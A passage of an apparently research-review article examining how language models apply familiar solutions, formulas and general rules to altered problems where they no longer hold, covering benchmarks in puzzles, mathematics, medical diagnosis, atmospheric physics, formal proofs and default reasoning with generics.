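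| Model | Control case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

When GPT-5 got the control case right, it got the altered case right 29% of the time (15.8/54.3) and wrong 71% of the time. It repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, so the default-answer share of its wrong answers is about 73% (51.9/71). The same calculation gives about 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. With 49 diseases to choose from, general confusion is unlikely to produce wrong answers that cluster this strongly.

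The explanation is less certain. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have learned stronger statistical expectations, which make them overlook contrary evidence. Yet they kept only records in which the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other. Such records would not obviously create a strong expectation of the first diagnosis. The misleading details left in the altered case, such as the relative's collapsed lung, may explain more of the errors.

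One finding may not settle these diagnoses, since a past clot makes an embolism more likely without proving it. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96%. They answered yes-or-no questions about each pair instead of diagnosing the patients unaided, so their review gives no human trap rate for comparison.

Each pair also needed at least two of three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to agree that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. All three models then performed poorly when they were tested themselves. This suggests that a model can often confirm the right diagnosis when someone proposes it but fail to reach it alone, although agreeing with a proposal is an easier task.

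### Matching answers and reading solutions

The default-answer share is easy to compute for MedEinst because every answer is the name of a disease, but it is harder to compute for mathematics. Huang and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer to a hard edit matched the answer to the original problem. It did in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) and 14 of GPT-4o's 169 (8%). The share was below 10% for 15 of the 18 models.

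This count misses many cases of overextension. If the edit changes a number, applying the old method to the new number gives a value that matches neither the original answer nor the right one. A model can also carry over what the original problem asked for. One original asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation. The altered version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13. A program that checks for the original answer, 5, can't trace this error to the original problem, though anyone comparing the two problems could.

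Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a remembered method or assumption. The estimate for o1-mini from matching was 15%. If 40% held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, remembered methods or assumptions would account for about 24 problems, or 9 of the 16.5 percentage points between simple and hard edits. The rest would come from difficulty and ordinary mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 40% represents only eight solutions.

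RoR-Bench provides less information about why models fail. GPT-4o marks each answer only as right or wrong, so the conclusion that models recite familiar solutions rests on examples and the size of the drop in accuracy. That conclusion is plausible for problems like the one about two cars, but the share of wrong answers that match the original problem's answer would be better evidence.

### Overlooking the change or overriding it

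The written reasoning of newer models gives some evidence of whether they miss an altered condition or notice it and disregard it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two using ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle changes the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which the population grows as each pair breeds, by making the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits stays constant. One reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as too trivial, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

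A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether it had taken in the conditions of the problem. Jang and colleagues then computed accuracy among only those responses:

accuracy given noticing = (responses that noticed and were right) / (responses that noticed)

They compared models with and without extended reasoning. These are the results on the puzzles:

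| Model | Noticed, without extended reasoning | Right if noticed | Noticed, with extended reasoning | Right if noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 74% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 74% | 97% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 80% | 66% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 70% | 94% | 69% |

With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B identified the conditions but still failed in about 59% of its responses, and it missed the conditions in only 4%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models mostly identify the change but don't act on it. Extended reasoning made the Qwen models much worse at acting on the conditions they had identified, but made no difference to Gemini.

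A second measure supports the same conclusion. Jang and colleagues scored each paragraph of a response for its similarity in meaning to the solutions of the original and altered problems, then computed the fraction of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until this fraction reached about 40% and then fell sharply. In reasoning models' failed responses, the fraction tended to rise as the reasoning drifted from the problem as written toward the familiar one.

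However, the judge's standard for "noticing" was loose. The judge was told to check whether part of the response resembled any step of the reference solution, which is not quite the same as recognizing the altered condition. The measure also depends on the judge seeing the model's reasoning. The judge found noticing in only 40% of the puzzle responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, but OpenAI does not release that model's full reasoning, so the judge may have had little of it to examine.

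The mathematics half has a more serious problem, because three of the six sample problems printed with solutions have faulty answer keys. One key gives x = 3 and x = −1 as solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, although x = −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. A third gives a minimum for a quantity that can get arbitrarily close to the stated number but never reaches it. A model that reasons carefully could lose points on all three. The puzzles are easier to check, so they provide better evidence.

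Longer reasoning is not always harmful. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on the 50 problems adapted from MATH from 26.5% to 38.5%, including problems with faulty answer keys. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early raised its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems by more, from 73% to 29%. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the models labeled "thinking" did better than the others. For example, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 failed. But o3's advantage may not come from longer reasoning, since the two models differ in other ways.

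In MedEinst, GPT-5 audited failed diagnoses, including its own, and human experts checked a subset. The audit found that GPT-5's explanations never mentioned the decisive finding in over 35% of its errors, mentioned it but made too little use of it in another 43%, and explained it away in 22%. Chen and colleagues describe the last two figures as shares of the cases where the model acknowledged the finding, but all three add up to about 100%, so they are more likely shares of all the errors. On that reading, GPT-5 mentioned the finding in almost two-thirds of its failures. It is less clear whether it noticed the finding in the remaining third, because a model may register a finding without writing it down.

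Models also explain away altered conditions in puzzles. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that have not eaten for years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the time to three days, one model answered that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The answer took the new number into account but adjusted the description of lions to keep the old solution.

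### When the odd detail looks like a slip

Overriding a condition may be reasonable, because people make typing errors. Someone who asks when two cars driving in opposite directions will meet has probably written the wrong word. Suppose that one in a hundred people who type out this problem get the direction wrong by accident, and one in a thousand change it as a trick. Ten out of eleven odd versions would then be mistakes, and answering the usual question would help most of the people who sent them. On this view, the benchmarks penalize models for a sensible interpretation of the question.

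Yan and colleagues told models that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. The average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points. The best result on the altered problems, from o1, rose from 30% to 41%. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that there were no typing errors. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt to forbid memorized solutions and "standard" interpretations, and five open models gained between 5 and 10 points.

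Charitable reading therefore explains only some of the errors, since most remain when the model is told to take the problem literally. These instructions also have drawbacks. With RoR-Bench's instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 21% to 32% on altered problems but fell from 82% to 44% on the originals. Models given this instruction often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they would question the definition of fairness and decline to answer. The instruction is also a hint that something is unusual.

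A better answer to the objection is to write altered problems that nobody would take for a mistake. A past blood clot is a normal entry in a medical record, and it doesn't suggest that the writer meant a collapsed lung. The order of the presenters in the round-table problem also looks deliberate. MedEinst and most of the hard edits in MATH-Perturb are therefore much less open to the objection than puzzles that depend on one odd word.

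One variant in *PHANTOM RECALL* places three ants at the corners of a triangle and has them all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The answer key gives the probability of a collision as 0, since the ants all walk the same way. The models answered 3/4, the solution to the familiar puzzle in which each ant picks a direction at random. The word "randomly" makes little sense if there is only one direction to pick, so the familiar reading is a reasonable guess.

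One model's response included the interpretation "randomly pick a direction" before giving 3/4. A user can see that assumption and correct it, which is not possible with an unexplained 3/4. The benchmark's accuracy score counts both responses as equally wrong.

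## Formulas and theorems used beyond their conditions

Questions about scientific formulas leave less room for argument about their meaning than puzzles and competition problems do, because textbooks and papers usually state where a formula holds and what replaces it elsewhere. But the formula itself doesn't show that range. In quantum mechanics, for instance, perturbation theory's simplest formula for estimating how a small disturbance changes a system's energy still returns a number when the disturbance is large. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that physics requires judging such approximations and that language models are still poor at it, but they offer no measurements.

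Ran and colleagues measured this in atmospheric science and neighboring fields. They built matched problems around 72 physical relationships, which they call mechanisms, including the carbon dioxide calculation. For each mechanism, two authors separately checked the standard formula, its limit and its replacement against a textbook or paper.

### Four versions of one problem

One mechanism concerns melting snow. The standard formula is

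melt = Q / (ρ × L)

where Q is the energy that reaches each square metre of snow, ρ is the density of water and L is the energy needed to melt a kilogram of ice, about 334 kilojoules. The formula holds for snow at 0 °C. Colder snow has to warm up before it melts, which uses some of the energy. In one outside problem, the standard formula gives 38.9 mm of meltwater and the correct answer is 28.2 mm.

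A snowpack of 170 kg per square metre at −10 °C would produce this pair of answers. Suppose it receives 13.0 megajoules per square metre. The standard formula assumes that all this energy melts ice, so it gives 38.9 kg of meltwater, a layer 38.9 mm deep. But warming the snow to 0 °C takes 170 × 10 × 2.1 kilojoules, or about 3.6 megajoules, and the remaining 9.4 megajoules melt 28.2 kg, or 28.2 mm. If the snow starts at −0.5 °C instead, warming it takes only 0.18 megajoules, so the correct answer is 38.4 mm and the standard formula is only 1.4% too high.

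Each mechanism has four versions of its problem. For this snowpack they would be:

| Version | Snow temperature | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | −0.5 °C | None |
| Outside | −10 °C | None |
| Formula given | −10 °C | The correct formula |
| Warning only | −10 °C | A warning that the standard treatment does not hold |

Ran and colleagues accepted a set of problems only if the standard formula's answer was within 2% of the correct one on the inside version and differed from it by at least 15% on the outside version. The snow example passes, with differences of 1.4% and 38%. The grader accepts anything within 5% of the correct answer, so the standard formula always earns full marks on the inside version and never on the outside version. Every version includes all the quantities the replacement formula needs, so a model can't tell the versions apart by whether the snowpack's mass is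 given.

The models answer by writing a short program, which the experimenters run. This removes most slips of arithmetic.

### Supplying the formula or only a warning

The main test covered nine models with publicly available weights, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"), which makes 16 configurations. All of them did worse outside than inside, by 13 to 57 percentage points. These are the gaps for six of the models:

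| Model | Inside minus outside, thinking off | Inside minus outside, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 points | 54.0 points |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 points | 35.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 points | 40.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 points | 53.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 points | 21.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 points | 12.8 points |

With thinking off, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 27.6 points. On a slightly revised set of the problems, also with thinking off, GPT-5.5 lost 12.4 points and GPT-5.4 lost 19.8.

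Qwen3-8B's gap between problems inside and outside a rule's conditions grew with thinking on, but thinking didn't necessarily make its answers to the outside problems worse. On a separate set of textbook problems, thinking raised the same model's accuracy from 27% to 54% on the originals and from 9% to 29% on altered versions, so the gap widened even though both improved.

On problems outside the standard formula's conditions, between 32% and 69% of the open models' wrong answers fell within 2% of the value the formula gives. This suggests that the models were applying the formula where it doesn't hold, though misapplying it doesn't explain many of the errors.

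Adding the correct formula to the problem removed most of the gap. Outside accuracy then came within 14 points of inside accuracy in all 16 configurations and was higher in some, though only six met the stricter criterion that Ran and colleagues had set in advance. The models could therefore do the outside calculation once they had the formula, so its difficulty explains little of the gap. Results on the hard edits in MATH-Perturb don't support the same conclusion about difficulty.

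Warning the models that the standard formula was wrong raised their accuracy on problems outside its conditions by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. A model that knew the replacement formula and had merely overlooked the boundary should have gained much more, so overlooking the boundary was not the only obstacle for most of these problems. The models either lacked the replacement formula or failed to retrieve it after the warning, and Ran and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish the two.

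The failures were also concentrated in particular mechanisms, as one would expect if the models lacked particular formulas. For seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the inside version failed the outside version. These include the warming effect of methane, which grows with the square root of its concentration, and the evaporation of a falling raindrop. If the models were generally inattentive to conditions, the failures would probably be spread more evenly, though some boundaries may be harder to spot.

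A test with a handbook complicates this explanation. On 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23% of the outside problems unaided. It solved 54% when the prompt included a handbook of 60 formulas that contained the right one for every problem, and 97% when the prompt included only the right formula. Adding the handbook thus raised accuracy by 31 points, and removing the need to choose a formula raised it by another 43. The result shows that a model can fail to use the replacement formula even when it is in the prompt, although finding the right entry among 60 involves more than checking a validity condition.

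### Calling a formula invalid and using it anyway

In another run, the models had to report with each answer whether the standard treatment was valid. DeepSeek V4 Flash marked it invalid on 32% of outside problems and 6% of inside problems, so its judgement carried some information but missed about two-thirds of the outside cases.

DeepSeek's judgement of whether the formula was valid had no visible effect on the kind of mistake it made. On problems outside the formula's conditions, 52% of its wrong answers matched the standard formula's value when it had called the formula valid, and 53% did when it had called the formula invalid. This comparison leaves out the right answers, so DeepSeek may still have been right more often when it had recognized that the formula didn't apply.

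A two-step test measured accuracy directly. The model first judged whether the standard treatment held. If it said no, one version of the next prompt reminded it of that verdict and told it to solve the problem accordingly, while the other only asked for a solution. On problems where the models had judged the treatment invalid, the reminder changed DeepSeek's accuracy by +2.5 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by −6.0, and either change could be due to chance. A model would behave this way if it had no replacement formula, or if it knew one but didn't use it.

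When prompted to recall the relevant formulas before solving, Qwen3.5-9B gained 11.3 points on outside problems, so it could evidently recall some formulas it had not been using. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### Textbook problems with one condition altered

Another set consisted of 46 altered textbook problems. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 solved 98.6% of them and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 97.1%. Both models did slightly worse on the unaltered originals, at 92.8% and 91.3%, so the alterations did not lower their scores.

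*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) alters one condition in each of 67 textbook problems so that the usual method gives a specific wrong answer. The researchers stored that answer in advance, which makes the default-answer share easy to compute. The original problems come from AtmosCoder-Bench, a collection of 436 that the same group published earlier that year.

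One altered problem has two balls, each 4 cm wide, on a frictionless table at 43° north. Their centers are 8 cm apart, and someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation bends their paths slightly, and the question is how fast they must go to just miss. If d is the diameter, S the distance between the centers and f a number that depends on latitude, the usual method gives

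v = f × S² / (4d)

It assumes that the deflection is small and that the balls meet in the middle. The exact answer is

v = f × (S² − d²) / (4d)

The usual method's answer is only 1% too high when the balls start ten diameters apart, but 33% too high when they start two diameters apart, as they do here. Of 27 attempts by nine model configurations, 18 gave the usual method's answer and 5 were right.

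In one run on another altered problem, GPT-5.5 wrote down the changed condition and then ignored it. The problem gives the average heat flow through a layer of air in which the flow falls steadily to zero at the top. The standard formula uses the flow at the surface, which is twice the average. GPT-5.5 labeled the given number "effective layer-averaged" in its program but used it as the surface value, so it got 2.80 metres per second instead of 3.53.

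The strongest models rarely failed. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 3% of the altered problems whose originals they had solved, compared with 36% for Qwen3.5-9B with thinking off. Of the six kinds of alteration, the hardest was pushing an approximation beyond its range, where the solve rate across all nine configurations was 42%. Changing only the numbers in a problem made no significant difference to any model, so unfamiliar numbers don't explain the failures.

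The leading models' scores were near-perfect partly because of how the problems were chosen. Ran and colleagues kept an altered problem only if a leading model could solve it when reasoning carefully, and GPT-5.5 itself proposed 62 of the 67. They acknowledge that this favors the strongest models. The 46 problems in the later study probably passed a similar filter. The 72 mechanisms did not have to be solvable by any model, and many need a relatively uncommon formula.

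Some models took both tests in the same setting, which shows how far a good score on one carries over to the other:

| Model | Original textbook problems | Altered textbook problems | Inside minus outside on the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking off | 69.6% | 56.5% | 26.5 points |
| GPT-5.5, thinking off | 79.0% | 78.3% | 12.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking on | 89.5% | 93.9% | 12.8 points |
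| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking on | 91.3% | 97.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5, thinking on | 92.8% | 98.6% | Not tested |

GPT-5.5 with thinking off and Gemma with thinking on lost no points on the altered textbook problems, but each lost over 12 points on the mechanisms. A model can therefore score near-perfectly on the textbook set and still have a gap on the mechanisms. Gemma's textbook scores cover 38 of the 46 altered problems.

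The textbook results support the claim that leading models with thinking on nearly always handle an altered condition when the solution isn't too hard for them. The results on the mechanisms support the claim that open models, and some leading ones with thinking off, misapply formulas whose replacements are less common. We don't know how leading models with thinking on would do on the mechanisms, and their gap could be close to zero or similar to Gemma's.

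### Training on answers, judgements and formulas

Ran and colleagues also trained small models on these mechanisms, without giving the formula in the prompt. Their basic method was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and training made programs like the correct ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. The researchers trained on half of the mechanisms and tested on both halves.

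This raised accuracy, including on problems outside the training set. Qwen3.5-9B went from 34.8% to 54.9% on the 46 altered textbook problems, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking off. But on the mechanisms they learned, the models became worse at identifying where the standard formula holds. The difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

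These two results are compatible because the training rewarded only the final answer. As with the logarithm for carbon dioxide, a model that always includes the heat needed to warm the snow before it melts gets both versions right without having learned where the simpler formula fails. Ran and colleagues accept that their models may have learned a more general formula rather than when to use each of the two. For the same reason, the inside problems are a weak test of overcorrection. Inside accuracy never fell by more than 10 points on a mechanism that a model had learned, but a model that used the replacement formula everywhere would lose no accuracy on these problems, since the two formulas agree there within 2%.

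The remaining errors also became more uniform. On the half of the mechanisms used for training, 30% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers outside the formula's conditions matched the standard formula before training, and 74.5% did after. Training had fixed many of the earlier errors, so the two figures cover different mechanisms and don't show that any particular error became worse. On the held-out mechanisms, where training fixed little, the share still rose by about 20 percentage points.

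#### Rewarding correct judgements

One variant rewarded the model partly for correctly reporting whether the standard formula was valid. This improved its judgement even on mechanisms it had not trained on. Compared with training on answers alone, the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate was 25 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen3-8B got better at judging whether a formula applies, but its outside accuracy on untrained mechanisms rose by only 2 to 9 points under any of the rewards, including this one. It had learned to say that a formula fails without learning what to use instead, which is consistent with the small effect of the warnings. Ran and colleagues had also required in advance that the variant's accuracy stay within three points of the model trained on answers alone. In the main analysis, the variant missed this part of their target for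 both models.

#### Supplying what the model never finds

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model sometimes produces. If all eight programs are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. When each program has a probability p of being right, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong programs is

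1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is 57% when p is 10%, about 8% when p is 1%, and zero when p is zero. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed all 1,280 attempts at each of 14 mechanisms. After reinforcement learning from the untouched model, it still had not learned 13 of them, whatever the reward. Qwen3.5-9B had only five such mechanisms and learned two of them.

To test whether Qwen3-8B had failed to learn some mechanisms because it lacked the formula, the researchers took 17 that it had rarely solved and had not learned. They randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four worked examples before reinforcement learning. Each example was a correct program that the model had written when given the formula. Final outside accuracy was 61 points higher with examples than without. The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 without.

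Most of this improvement came during reinforcement learning. A single example raised accuracy to just 3.3%, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to then raise it to 55%. Training on a plain sentence stating the formula, instead of on a program that used it, made no clear difference.

The other method was distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's predictions word by word. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3-8B with the correct formula in its prompt. On seven mechanisms that the student had never solved, the student's outside accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. It stayed at 0% when the teacher had no formula or the formula for a different mechanism. The content of the formula therefore mattered, although seven mechanisms is a small sample and the comparison runs were not repeated.

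Neither worked examples nor distillation detectably changed how well the models judged validity. It is also unclear how far a formula learned this way carries over to new problems, because the training and test problems used the same templates. In the one case Ran and colleagues could trace, every model trained on a template about the weight of water in clouds mastered it, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook problem that needed the same correction. They trained only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. When they repeated the worked-example experiment on another small model, Ministral 3 8B, the effect was similar in size (50 points) but too uncertain to meet their criterion.

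### Real theorems in the wrong setting

A theorem's conditions are explicitly part of its statement. By the intermediate value theorem, for example, a function that is continuous over an interval and goes from −1 to 1 must equal 0 somewhere in between. The function 1/x goes from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1 without ever equaling 0. The theorem does not apply because 1/x is not continuous over that interval. In research mathematics, a violated condition can be much harder to spot.

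*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight attempted proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. The attempts addressed three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research whose answers were not public. All eight failed, and each relied on at least one unjustified claim.

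In four of the eight proofs, the model presented the claim as common knowledge. In one of these, it called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. In the other four, the model used a genuine result or technique in a setting that it does not cover. For example, it applied a known formula for a certain kind of integral to a question about a modified ("twisted") integral, as if the modification made no difference, but the formula doesn't cover twisted integrals.

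Checking the citations would not expose this error, since the theorem exists and the model states it correctly. The audit's tool searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks a language model whether the claim needed support. It found problems in the four proofs that used such phrases, but in none of the four that applied a result in the wrong setting. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that comparing each named theorem's conditions with the problem would have caught three of those four.

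The audit gives examples of the error but doesn't measure how often it occurs. One person judged only eight proofs, and the three questions were chosen because models had already made unsupported claims or invented citations on them. None of the questions had a matched version in which the borrowed theorem did apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

Newer models still have trouble checking proofs for errors. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 888 proofs, written by other models, that experts had marked as valid or invalid. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs and 21% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38% and 4%. Counting only rejections that identified the right error, GPT-5.5 caught 55% of the invalid proofs. These proofs contained errors of all kinds. The researchers favored plausible proofs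 that were hard to judge, so the scores would probably be higher on a typical sample.

More specific instructions may help. The audit prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of models on randomly chosen conjectures, requires the checking model to list the decisive steps it has verified, including the conditions of every outside result the proof uses. The model still has to judge whether those conditions hold.

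### What a formal proof checker enforces

A formal proof checker removes that judgement. In Lean, a widely used checker, a theorem works like a function whose inputs include a proof of each of its conditions. To apply the intermediate value theorem, a model must supply a proof that the function is continuous on the interval. No such proof exists for 1/x between −1 and 1, so the condition remains as an unproved goal and Lean rejects the step.

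An accepted Lean proof is very informative, but a rejected one is harder to interpret. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a Lean benchmark for applied mathematics, lists unresolved side conditions among the causes of failed proofs, in the same category as mismatched data types and notation problems. Other attempts fail because the model can't find what it needs in Lean's library. A rejection may therefore mean that the theorem doesn't apply, or that it does and the model couldn't prove its conditions in Lean, so the rate of rejected proofs doesn't measure how often models use theorems beyond their conditions.

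The checker also takes the statement of the problem as given. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 so that users don't have to prove that every denominator is nonzero. As a result, a user can prove in Lean that 1/x equals 0 for some x between −1 and 1, by taking x = 0, even though this is false in ordinary mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) treats mismatched domains and definitions as distinct types of error in formal benchmarks. It found that language models can flag most faulty problems but also raise many false alarms, so people still have to check.

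Lean could prevent misuse of a physics formula in the same way if someone wrote the formula's validity condition as a hypothesis. It would then reject any use of the straight-line rule for carbon dioxide unless the user proved that the increase was below a stated limit, which the user would still have to choose.

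## General statements that have exceptions

"Birds fly" is true, although penguins and ostriches do not fly. Linguists call such a statement a *generic*, meaning a generalization about a kind of thing without a word like "all" or "most" to specify how many members it covers. Similarly, English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". The boundary of "birds fly" is a set of cases, including penguins, ostriches and birds with a broken wing, that a model has to know or read about. The straight-line rule for carbon dioxide instead has a threshold and fails once the increase is too large.

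The truth of a generic statement doesn't depend only on how many members of the group fit it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most of them are.

A model overextends "birds fly" if it concludes that a penguin flies. It overcorrects if, after reading that penguins don't fly, it rejects the rule altogether or no longer concludes that an ordinary bird flies.

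### Conclusions that new information can cancel

*Default reasoning* means drawing a conclusion that is reasonable given the available information and withdrawing it if the case turns out to be an exception. Someone told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, so default reasoning, which lacks it, is also called *nonmonotonic* reasoning. A good default reasoner withdraws a conclusion only when new information bears on the case, so a test needs to add both relevant and irrelevant information.

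Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, gave seven open models a conversation in which the model had already agreed that a generic such as "Birds fly" was true. The next message added one sentence and asked again whether the generic was true. The added sentence was an exception (penguins don't fly), a supporting example (owls fly) or something unrelated (hoes can be used to cut grass). Half of the experiment used everyday generics and half used abstract ones, such as "Birds have property P".

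When given an exception, all seven models agreed with the general statements significantly less often, and four never agreed with the abstract ones. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as in line with human default reasoning, but it looks more like overcorrection. By their own account, people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, whereas a strictly classical reasoner would reject it.

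It is unclear how much of the drop in agreement the exceptions caused. Agreement with the everyday generics fell below 50% for four of the models even after an unrelated sentence. Mixtral agreed with fewer than 10% of the abstract statements even after a supporting example. Repeating a question may suggest that the first answer was wrong, so only the additional drop after an exception, compared with an unrelated sentence, is evidence about exceptions. Changing one's mind about the abstract statements is also defensible, because someone whose only evidence about property P is that eagles lack it has little reason to believe that birds have it.

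### Sheep without horns

Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, asked about a new member of a kind instead of the generic itself. Their prompts stated, for example, that sheep have horns and that a Yeb (an invented word) is a sheep. The model then judged whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns or, in a separate question, that it doesn't. Some prompts also mentioned an exception, such as sheep whose horns have been removed for safety. These are the shares of "yes" answers:

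| Model | "A Yeb has horns", no exception mentioned | "A Yeb has horns", exception mentioned | "A Yeb does not have horns", exception mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% | 44.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5% | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% | 3.7% |

Nothing in the prompt suggests that the Yeb has lost its horns, so a default reasoner should still conclude that it has them. GPT-4 usually reached that conclusion, while the two older models almost never applied the rule.

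However, the question was whether the conclusion *logically follows*. Strictly, neither conclusion does, because a Yeb could be an exception whether or not anyone mentions one. A model that switches from "yes" to "no" on the first conclusion therefore moves to the strictly correct answer. GPT-3.5's 58% for "A Yeb does not have horns" is harder to defend, since that conclusion follows neither strictly nor by default. Allaway and colleagues partly defend it by suggesting that someone who mentions hornless sheep just before asking about a Yeb may be hinting that the Yeb is one. In experiments with people, the choice and number of exceptions also affected whether they applied a generic to a new case.

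Allaway and colleagues tested for overextension by asking whether models accept universal statements such as "all birds can fly". People in earlier experiments made this mistake too, accepting "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and almost 20% of the time even when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. On 1,000 statements about animals, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected the universal version and accepted an exception to it about 71% of the time. The reported figures imply that the models accepted both the universal version and the exception for about a quarter of the statements, so not knowing the exceptions explains few of their errors.

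### Exceptions that concern something else

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Each pattern had 20 ordinary versions and 20 with invented words. The models said "yes" or "no" when asked whether one could reasonably infer the conclusion. The table gives the average accuracy of all 28 models on seven of the patterns, with an example of each.

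| Premises | Conclusion | Right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes | 80.5% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety does not fly. | Tweety flies. | No | 87.0% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety is a sparrow. | Tweety flies. | Yes | 75.8% |
| Birds fly. Whales swim. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes | 73.0% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A is not on the table. | B is on the table. | Yes | 59.2% |
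| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A is not on the table. B is red. | B is on the table. | Yes | 60.6% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A may be an exception. | B is on the table. | Yes | 62.1% |

An irrelevant fact or rule lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points compared with the simplest pattern. An exception about a different object lowered accuracy by about 20 points, even when it was only a possible exception. Many models stopped applying the rule to block B because of something they had read about block A. The problems about blocks are also longer, which may explain part of the drop. Most of the leading models did well on these problems, but one version of GPT-4o was at chance on two of the three patterns, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was well below chance on the first.

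Kirkpatrick and Sterken also report an overall score for 15 patterns whose answers are uncontroversial among experts. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and GPT-4 93.5%. Random guessing would score 50%, but the right answer appears to be "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so always answering "yes" would score about 80%. The best models are clearly above that, but for the eleven models that scored between 78% and 89%, the overall score alone is weak evidence of default reasoning.

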